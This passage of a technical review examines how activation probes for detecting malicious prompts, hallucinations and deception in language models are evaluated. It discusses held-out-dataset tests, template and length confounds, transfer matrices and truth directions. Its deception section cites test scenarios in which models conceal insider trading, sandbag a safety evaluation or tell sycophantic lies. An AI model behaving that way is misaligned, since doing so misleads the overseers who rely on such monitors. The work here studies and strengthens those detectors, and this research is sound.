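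The probes failed badly on some of the single-class datasets. APIGen-MT consists of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools, and all five probes flagged at least 97% of them as malicious. The training data included other harmless examples of tool use, but also thousands of attacks on models that use tools, and the probes may have flagged these conversations because they resembled those attacks. On xLAM, another harmless tool-use dataset, the linear probe was right 7.3% of the time and the attention probe 99.5%.

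David and colleagues improved the single-token probe by appending a short, fixed text after the user's message and training the probe on the activations at the end of that text. Accuracy on held-out datasets rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, and the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 38.9% to 47.2%. They suggest that the fixed text gives the probe a more consistent context.

### Training on one dataset per class

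The drop can be far worse when the training data are less varied. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmless dataset and one malicious dataset, so source and label were the same thing throughout training. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested on three other datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless half of the training data:

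| Malicious training data | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe caught none of the HarmBench requests. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

Each of the three test sets contains only one class, so these accuracies don't directly measure ranking, and a different threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

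A further experiment suggests that the probes had learned the style of their malicious dataset. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in such datasets with something harmless while keeping the structure of each sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless, but 96.0% after GPT-4o had also rephrased them.

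### Objections to LODO

**Related datasets make the test too easy.** Holding out AdvBench leaves HarmBench in the training data, and both contain direct harmful requests. When Fomin held out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues found similar accuracy on AdvBench with a probe trained on neither dataset. Across the whole collection, holding out entire categories lowered the pooled AUROC by a further 2.8 points.

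Exact copies cause the same problem. Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Holding out one dataset leaves any copies of its prompts in the other datasets, so the copies have to be deleted first, although Fomin writes that LODO eliminates this leakage.

**Holding out an unusual dataset can make the test too hard.** InjecAgent is Fomin's only source of attacks in tool responses, so holding it out removes every example of them from training. A developer who knows that the detector will face such attacks would train on examples of them. Datasets can also disagree about the label. The deepset collection includes prompts that its creators labeled as attacks because they seek politically biased answers, and a probe trained on other datasets is unlikely to flag them. A low LODO score may therefore reflect missing examples or a different definition of "malicious",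 even if the probe has learned no shortcut.

**A deployed probe may mostly receive text from familiar sources.** A company that monitors its own customer service chats can label examples from them to train a probe. Future inputs will resemble the training data, so a test on new examples from the same source is closer to actual use than LODO. Both the attacks and the ordinary chats in the test should still come from that source, because if the attacks came from a public benchmark, the probe could tell them apart by dataset. Attackers can also write prompts unlike any in the training data, and LODO offers little assurance about these because its held-out datasets were not written to defeat the probe.

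**There are few datasets to hold out.** Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled LODO score. The interval is narrow because Fomin treats 105,000 prompts as the sample. A developer who wants to predict the probe's accuracy on an eighteenth dataset has only 17 observations, which range from 43% to over 99%.

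## Surface clues that both tests can miss

A probe can do well within every dataset and on every held-out dataset without detecting truth or deception, if another feature separates the two classes in the same way in all of them. In the previous section's example, a probe that used one direction shared by all datasets had an AUROC of 1.0 on every test. That direction could encode truth, but it could also encode length if the false statements tended to be longer.

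Shared clues are likely whenever researchers make all their examples the same way. They often collect deceptive answers by instructing a model to lie and honest ones by only asking the question. The instruction to lie then marks the deceptive class on every topic, even when the classes are balanced.

### One template, three subjects

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct give one honest and one false answer for each of 12 facts in geography, 12 in science and 12 in history. A logistic regression trained on the last token's activations in one subject and tested on another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six train-test combinations. Cross-validation within a subject gave the same score.

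But every request for a lie used the same template, which began "Let's play a fiction game", while every request for an honest answer was a short, direct question. Nyoma points out that the probe may have learned this difference. Each transfer test has only 144 pairs of a false and an honest answer, and a probe could rank all of them correctly by detecting only the template or only the length of the request. In a related experiment, requests for lies averaged 72.9 tokens and requests for honest answers averaged 42.8.

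Holding out a subject changes the facts but keeps the template. Holding out a format changes how the researcher obtains the lies. Consider three imaginary probes. One adds a point if the answer is a lie, another adds a point if the prompt uses the fiction-game template, and a third adds one point for a lie and three for the template. Their AUROCs would be:

| What the probe reads | New subject, same template | Lies obtained another way | Template on honest answers only |
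|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Template | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both, template more strongly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Testing on a new format is enough to detect a probe that uses only the template, but detecting one that uses both the template and truth requires a test in which the template and the label disagree.

Nyoma also tested a change of format, using a bluffing game in which the model must make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families, so some of the signal doesn't depend on the wording. The drop from 1.000 doesn't measure how much the template contributed, because these probes used a different input, the similarity of each activation vector to the vectors for 48 neutral prompts. Both games also require a falsehood, so a probe that detects requests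 to mislead could pass this test.

To rule out length as a clue, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens. A probe trained on English lies still had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Across model families, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 scored 0.87 to 0.90 with padding, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the padding, so the cause of that drop is unclear. Padding also introduces a new clue, since only the honest prompts contain the "Note:" tokens.

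### Text-only baselines

A simple text classifier can show how well wording alone predicts the label. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short word sequences without representing what a sentence means, on the same malicious and harmless prompts as their probes. With single words and pairs of words, its accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00, and usually above 0.95, which was competitive with the probes.

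Similar problems affect hallucination detectors, which look for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that simple rules based on response length can rival complex detectors.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six hallucination datasets. In four of them, including HaluEval, the prompt contains ready-made correct and hallucinated answers. In the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, a model wrote the answers freely and an automated judge or human experts labelled them afterwards. The text baseline measures how much the wording of the hallucinated answer overlaps with that of the correct one, giving more weight to rare words. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

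| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.98 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT (supervised probe) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA (supervised probe) | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's method, here with logistic regression in place of their neural network. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which uses changes in activations between four of the upper layers. The last three methods don't need examples that people have labelled as hallucinations.

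The baseline's score of 0.98 is hard to compare with the probes' scores because its formula compares two known answers to the same question instead of classifying one response. It also needs the correct answer, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

A second experiment gives better evidence that HaluEval inflates scores. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. But wording may not explain the whole drop, because a model's own mistakes could be subtler than the ones ChatGPT wrote for the benchmark.

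Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that benchmark flaws explain much of the reported progress, and that most established detectors are near chance under controlled conditions. However, MIND and HaloScope were already at chance on HaluEval, so the ready-made answers had not inflated their scores in this comparison. DRIFT and SAPLMA are the main exceptions to the poor results, each averaging 0.879 on HaluBench across 12 language models.

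That result is encouraging, but HaluBench may contain surface clues too. The text baseline scores 0.77 there in the main results but about 0.50 in a diagram in the same paper. The RAGTruth results are also inconsistent. Every method falls between 0.43 and 0.57 according to the body text, but the table includes one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The method with the 0.78 score measures how much the activations vary when the model answers the same prompt several times. If that score is correct, some detection is possible on RAGTruth.

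### What a matching baseline proves

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a result as an artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline's. They argue that differences in wording then explain the detector's performance. But even equal scores don't show that two classifiers use the same evidence. Suppose a word counter and a probe each rank 90% of pairs correctly. They might make the same mistakes, or they might make entirely different ones and disagree on 20% of the pairs.

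Two classifiers can rank answers identically for different reasons, as in Jayabahu's secret-bit game. If every false answer is longer than every true one, a truth detector and a length counter both get an AUROC of 1.0.

If a baseline that uses only wording matches the probe's score, then wording is enough to get that score on that test set, and the score is not evidence that the probe detects anything deeper. Examples in which wording and label disagree can show which one the probe follows, as Wang and colleagues' harmless requests to "make a bread" did. Checking the pairs that the baseline ranks incorrectly takes less work. If the probe ranks most of those correctly, it must be using something that the baseline misses.

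Word counts are a useful baseline because they contain little information about whether an unfamiliar statement is true. A language model computes its activations from text, so a sufficiently capable classifier given the same text could match any probe, including one that detects false statements. If a large language model matches a probe, the probe may still be detecting truth.

### JSON in the prompt

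*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline even simpler than counting words, based only on the type of task. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data, which is organised in labelled fields. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2-7B's business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

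Labelling every business description a hallucination and everything else correct gives an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, which Dubanowska and colleagues treat as the state of the art, has 0.73. It estimates how much the model relies on the supplied text and how much on what it learned in training. The last column below gives results for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a separate question-answering dataset:

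| Detector | All tasks | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

When each task is evaluated separately, ReDeEP does worse than chance on the business descriptions, while logistic regression does modestly better than chance on all three tasks. The signal that logistic regression finds doesn't carry over to SQuAD.

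This clue identifies which task within a dataset a text came from, so scoring the probe on each task separately exposes it. Per-task scoring would still miss a template that marked the lies in every task.

Some of the transfer results may understate how well the probes ranked responses. In tests across RAGTruth's tasks, the autoencoder classifier sometimes labelled every response a hallucination and had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Computing AUROC from those yes-or-no predictions instead of the underlying scores would give that value. If it was computed that way, a shift in the scores could have produced 0.5 even if the classifier still ranked the responses well. SAPLMA also labelled every SQuAD response a hallucination, but its AUROC of 0.55 suggests that it did rank them poorly.

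### Changing the style of the answers

A test can also change the format while keeping the questions and labels the same. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this with four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with a system prompt asking for a deliberately false answer. Probes on the last token of the response had AUROCs of at least 0.998.

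Kumar then added the same style instruction to both prompts, such as answering like a pirate, a five-year-old or a robot. Across eight styles, the average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. One possible reason is that larger models follow style instructions more fully, which overwrites the differences the probe had learned.

Next, Kumar trained probes on the original answers and four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. These are the average AUROCs on the four styles absent from training:

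| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary training, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Training with varied styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the collapse to narrow training data, but the choice of layer seems to matter at least as much. For the 27B model, most of the apparent recovery from 0.485 came when the second experiment switched from layer 27 to layer 34, before any varied training. Varied training then raised the score from 0.921 to 0.983.

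The varied styles also left the most obvious clue in place, because every deceptive prompt still told the model to give a false answer. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the responses to these prompts contained the correct answer anyway. The original probes separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 for the 4B and 27B models. The check for correct answers was crude (it counted "World War II" as false because the answer key had "WWII"), but a probe that detected false answers should still have shown some difference between failed and successful lies.

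The probes may therefore detect the instruction to lie. Kumar suggests that this could still help flag a model operating under deceptive instructions. It would not show whether a particular answer is false.

A text-only baseline did not reveal the problem. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, but it was evidently given only the responses, since the system prompts alone separate the two classes perfectly. Its low score does not show that the probes found something beyond the text, because the activations at the end of a response also depend on the system prompt. A fair text baseline has to include all the text the model has processed by the point where the probe takes its activations.

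### Controls for shared clues

**Matched pairs** are pairs of examples that differ in their label and in as little else as possible. Matching only the question is not enough, because the instructions can still differ between honest and false answers, as they did in Nyoma's and Kumar's comparisons. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes a stricter comparison that puts true and false answers under the same system prompt, which gives the model a persona with false beliefs. The researcher supplies the answers, so a probe cannot use the prompt to tell which one is false.

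The answers still differ, and the model may assign one a higher probability than the other. The same study therefore includes test sets in which the true answers tend to be the less likely ones, the ones the persona would reject, or the ones that disobey the instructions. A probe that tracks likelihood, the persona's views or obedience instead of truth should score below 0.5 on the corresponding test. In any matched design, the natural measure is the share of pairs in which the probe scores the positive example higher, which treats each pair as its own domain.

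Researchers can also test a probe by keeping the response fixed and changing the instruction. Jayabahu inserted responses that did not state the secret bit and so could not be lies, but probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received. A high AUROC for separating honest from deceptive instructions therefore does not by itself show that a probe detects lies.

**A text-only baseline** can test whether the matching worked. If a word-based classifier given the prompts and responses still separates the classes in new pairs, a clue remains. A score near 0.5 is evidence only against clues that the classifier could have found. For example, word counts ignore order, so they would miss a template that rearranges the same words.

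**Changing the format while keeping the label fixed** shows whether a probe responds to the format alone. *Position* (2026) describes honest examples that resemble deception: sarcasm, games that call for wrong answers only, characters such as a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs, and requests to translate or recite someone else's deceptive line. Deception probes often flagged these as deceptive. Because every example is honest, the test measures only false alarms, and measuring misses would require deceptive answers in ordinary formats.

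Whether these are false alarms depends on what the probe is for. A wrong answer in a game that calls for one misleads nobody, but a developer who wants to catch every statement the model represents as false would want the probe to flag it. By the stricter definition, the answers in Nyoma's fiction game are not deceptive either.

Testing a probe with only one wording of each instruction is also not enough. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* analyzed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of training data, layer or tokens. A probe's score may therefore change considerably with a different system prompt, even if the questions and labels stay the same.

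## Whether truth and deception probes carry over to new datasets

A probe that detects truth itself should also work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Researchers often check this with a transfer matrix. They train a separate probe on each dataset and test every probe on every dataset, so K datasets give K² AUROCs. Usually each row is a training dataset and each column is a test dataset, though some papers swap them. Cells on the diagonal measure performance on new examples from the training dataset, and the other cells measure transfer. Each cell compares examples from a single test dataset, so a score that depends only on which dataset an example came from would get 0.5 in every cell.

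### Reading a transfer matrix

Earlier research found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers can predict whether it will answer a trivia question wrongly. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons also predict errors in other fields. In each of six fields, they measured how strongly each neuron contributed to its layer's output, then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These are the average AUROCs over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

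| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
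| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The diagonal averages an AUROC of 0.783 and the other cells average 0.563. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, so the average advantage over chance falls from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the drop as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power, which is the loss measured from 0.

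The diagonal cell in each column shows how well a classifier does on a test dataset when it is trained on the same dataset. For code, that score is only 0.585, so the other classifiers' low scores on code are weak evidence about transfer. Without code, the diagonal cells average 0.82 and the rest average 0.59, so code does not explain the gap.

Transfer between the legal and science questions was better than average, and with Mistral-7B it reached 0.873 in one direction and 0.845 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields depend on the same kind of logical reasoning. But both datasets are multiple-choice tests, so the shared format could also explain the result.

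### AUROCs well below 0.5

Some transfers in individual models were much worse than chance. With Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it scored a wrong answer above a right one in only 21% of pairs. Multiplying its scores by −1 would reverse the order of every pair and raise the AUROC to 0.790. The scores therefore carry information about which answers are wrong, but with the sign reversed.

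Whether a probe's AUROC on a new dataset is above or below 0.5 depends on the angle between the probe's weight vector w and δ, the average activation vector of the dataset's positive examples minus that of its negative examples. On average, the probe scores positives higher than negatives by w·δ. The AUROC is normally above 0.5 when w·δ is positive, about 0.5 when w and δ are at right angles, and below 0.5 when they point in roughly opposite directions.

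If a probe's scores are reversed on a new dataset, a developer needs labelled examples from that dataset to know to flip its sign. Choosing the sign using the test labels inflates the results. If a researcher always reports the higher of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, a useless probe tested on 25 positives and 25 negatives will score about 0.57 on average.

Reversed cells also make averages hard to interpret. Transfer scores of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, the same as two scores at chance, so the full matrix is more useful than its average.

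Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons which predict errors in one field can predict correct answers in another, but a simpler explanation could also be that the model favors one answer on each task. The code and moral tasks each have two possible answers. If a model answers "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on the other, "yes" suggests an error on the first task and a correct answer on the second. A classifier that detects only the model's answer would then transfer with its sign reversed. Chance could also account for some of the extreme values, since test sets had as few as 26 examples.

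### Negated statements

Four sentences illustrate why a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann found:

| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia. | No | Yes |

In affirmative statements, the two labels always agree, which is the perfect aliasing described earlier. A probe that detects only whether the city and country match would have an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones.

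Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

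To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions. The difference between true and false statements changes sign with negation along the first direction but not along the second. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the second dominated. *Truth is Universal* had analyzed layer 12 and described a two-dimensional representation of truth. Poulis and colleagues argue that this two-dimensional representation was a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of how it represents truth.

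A researcher who tested only layer 7 would report that the probe fails completely on negated statements, while one who tested a middle layer would report that it succeeds. Probes at the two layers would score almost the same on affirmative statements, so a within-dataset test could not show which layer to use.

Even at layer 25, transfer depended on task difficulty. A probe trained on simple city statements also worked on statements that joined two facts, but did much worse when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. Training on lists of two cities helped little, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal.

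Poulis and colleagues also found surprisingly good transfer between unrelated subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple, negated and joined city statements. Shared vocabulary can hardly explain this transfer. Training on equations with two operations gave a lower AUROC, but it also rose to 0.96 when the prompt first asked the model whether the statement was correct, so the prompt affects how general a truth direction appears to be.

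### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, generated the answers, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. Probes transferred well among three datasets of factual questions but poorly to or from the biology and mathematics datasets.

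A more varied training set did not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of seven datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The probe always did substantially worse than one trained on the left-out dataset itself. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of small neural networks made little difference.

They then tested whether a combination of the six other probes could match the seventh, using labelled examples from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six weight vectors. This sum also did worse than an ordinary probe trained on the seventh dataset. A probe trained on all seven datasets at once did about as well as the plain sum of the seven separate weight vectors. We would expect this if each dataset has its own direction, as in the earlier example of a probe that adds up unrelated directions.

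Azizian and colleagues tried to choose a threshold that would accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers in an unfamiliar dataset. A standard calibration method accepted 25% on average, but at least 47% in a fifth of the tests. A more cautious method accepted 9% of the wrong answers on average, but only 24% of the right ones.

The title's claim that the directions are orthogonal is harder to support. Azizian and colleagues call directions nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Cosine similarity was only moderately correlated with transfer (0.59).

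Their probes also had a different task from those of Poulis and colleagues. A model can encode that "Paris is in Australia" is false, but it may not encode that it has just made an arithmetic mistake. To predict such mistakes, a probe may have to use signs of difficulty, as Bulut found for mathematics problems. Those signs could well differ between a long calculation and a question about an obscure person, even if the model represents falsehoods like the one about Paris in the same way across datasets.

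### How a shared direction can stay hidden

Even when a probe fails to transfer between datasets, they may share a truth direction that training did not find. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier researchers overlooked this possibility.

Suppose the activations contain one shared measurement and one specific measurement for each dataset. The shared measurement averages one standard deviation higher for true statements in every dataset. Each specific measurement averages three standard deviations higher for true statements in its own dataset, but is pure noise in the others. All the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and the datasets are balanced and equal in size. We can calculate how a linear probe would do after training on different numbers of datasets. (The calculation uses linear discriminant analysis, a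 close relative of logistic regression.)

| Datasets in training | AUROC on those datasets | AUROC on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

A probe that used only the shared measurement would have an AUROC of 0.76 on every dataset. But training on one dataset gives the measurement specific to that dataset three times as much weight as the shared one, because it separates the classes better there. On a new dataset, that measurement adds only noise, and the AUROC drops to 0.59. With more datasets in training, each specific measurement helps on a smaller share of the examples and gets less weight.

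So failed transfer shows that the probe did not isolate a general direction. It does not show that no such direction exists.

### General and specific directions together

Ying and colleagues propose that language models have some truth directions that work for all types of truth, some that work for several types, and some that work for only one. They built datasets of definitions, empirical facts, logical statements, facts about fiction and ethical judgements, and trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of these datasets worked well on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

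The same probes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two datasets of lies. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a fictional expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted the model's second answer as a lie if it changed to agree with the expert. In the honest examples, the expert preferred the model's original answer. Some of these "lies" may be sincere, since a model might reasonably defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject. If so, a probe that tracked the model's belief would have little to detect.

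In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label *true* statements as lies in this dataset, because the user expects false ones. A probe that tracked only factual truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked whether the statement met the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The observed AUROC was 0.55, which fits neither. Conversely, a probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It had apparently learned something about factual truth, but with the sign reversed, because true statements were labeled as lies in its training data.

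A probe trained jointly on all these types of truth and lies did well on every dataset. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general direction, but the training data included both datasets of lies, and cross-validation tested the probe only on new examples from those same datasets. The probe may therefore have added a separate direction for each kind of lie. Their list of the joint probe's training data does not include three older sets of deceptive responses, so its success on those may be true transfer.

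The same question applies to another of their results, five directions at right angles to one another that each separated true from false across all their datasets. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. But if every dataset has several directions specific to it, adding these up in different combinations could produce several such "general" directions. The transfer between the five types of statement is better evidence for a shared direction, because each of those probes was trained on only one type.

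Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on varied data but warn that these detectors may still miss unfamiliar kinds of deception. They think detecting sycophantic lies still requires examples of them. How well probes carry over also depends on the model's own training. Probes trained on factual statements had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lies with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.74 for the base model, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant.

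Their analysis also helps explain why cosine similarity can mislead. For most pairs of datasets, the cosine between the two probes was near zero, even when transfer was excellent. They proposed a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. Directions in which the activations hardly vary barely affect the scores, so they have little effect on the measure. The measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROCs, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

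The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test dataset. If that dataset's own probe separates true from false almost perfectly, another probe should do well to the extent that its scores agree with that probe's. The measure cannot predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, since calculating it requires a probe trained on that dataset. But it does show that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence for separate truth directions. This criticism does not apply to the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured, which does not depend on cosines.

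### Joint training with a dataset left out

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran the test that the joint result above mostly lacks. They trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to given questions, first on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then tested transfer to a science quiz (SciQ), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and a set of factual claims (FEVER). Next, they trained on several datasets at once but always left the test dataset out. The table averages the results over the three test datasets. The last column, for probes trained on the test dataset itself, is calculated from their separate results and uses slightly different settings:

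| Model | TruthfulQA only | Several datasets, test dataset left out | Test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Joint training considerably improved the probes for the five newer models. The probes had not trained on the test dataset, so a direction specific to that dataset cannot explain the improvement. Some of the signal must be shared across datasets, although it could still be a surface clue common to all of them.

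The two smaller GPT-2 models had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.54 after joint training. All three GPT-2 models are smaller than the other five and have not been trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear which difference matters.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. Cho and colleagues also report transfer results for each dataset separately. For Qwen2-1.5B, these average 0.65 instead of 0.53, which would reduce the gain from 32 points to 20. For GPT-2-Large, they average 0.56, which would leave no gain. Mistral-7B's transfer results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.20.

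The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99, and Cho and colleagues conclude that a correctness signal is present but points in a different direction. However, HaluEval is a doubtful example because these probes may have learned the wording of its ready-made answers instead of correctness.

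Transfer also depended on how Cho and colleagues fitted the probe. When they first reduced the activations to five dimensions chosen for their association with the label, the AUROC of a Qwen2-7B probe trained on TruthfulQA rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. The training examples were the same, so part of the original failure came from fitting a probe with thousands of weights to a small dataset.

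Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test, but the two sets of results are partly compatible. Azizian and colleagues compared joint training with training on the test dataset itself, and by that standard joint training also falls short for the newer models in the table, by 3 to 14 points. Cho and colleagues emphasise the gain over training on TruthfulQA alone. The tests also differed in ways that could affect transfer. Azizian and colleagues used answers the model had written, included mathematics, and took activations mainly from the last layer, whereas Cho and colleagues used ready-made answers and mostly middle layers.

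### Deception

For deception, the reported results range from nearly perfect transfer to none. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two simple kinds of data: contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and short role-play scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs on the evaluation datasets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

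Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also chose a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and at that threshold their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Recognising the source of a response would help a probe more with this second result than with the first, because the deceptive responses and the ordinary chats come from different datasets. The researchers consider the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

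Smaller models gave very different results on three of the same datasets, which cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset. Over all 30 transfers to another dataset, the average was 0.468. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Smaller models |
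|---|---|---|
| Model with the probe | Llama-3.3-70B | Five models, 1B to 9B |
| Model that wrote the responses | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Training data | Contrasting instructions or simple role-play | One of the three test datasets |
| AUROC on other datasets | 0.96 to 0.999 | 0.468 on average |

The smaller models only read responses that Llama-3.3-70B had written. A model with 1 billion parameters may lack the knowledge to identify the larger model's deliberately wrong answers as wrong, and it has no intention to deceive for a probe to detect. The low transfer scores therefore don't contradict the results for the larger model. Differences in training data could also explain part of the gap.

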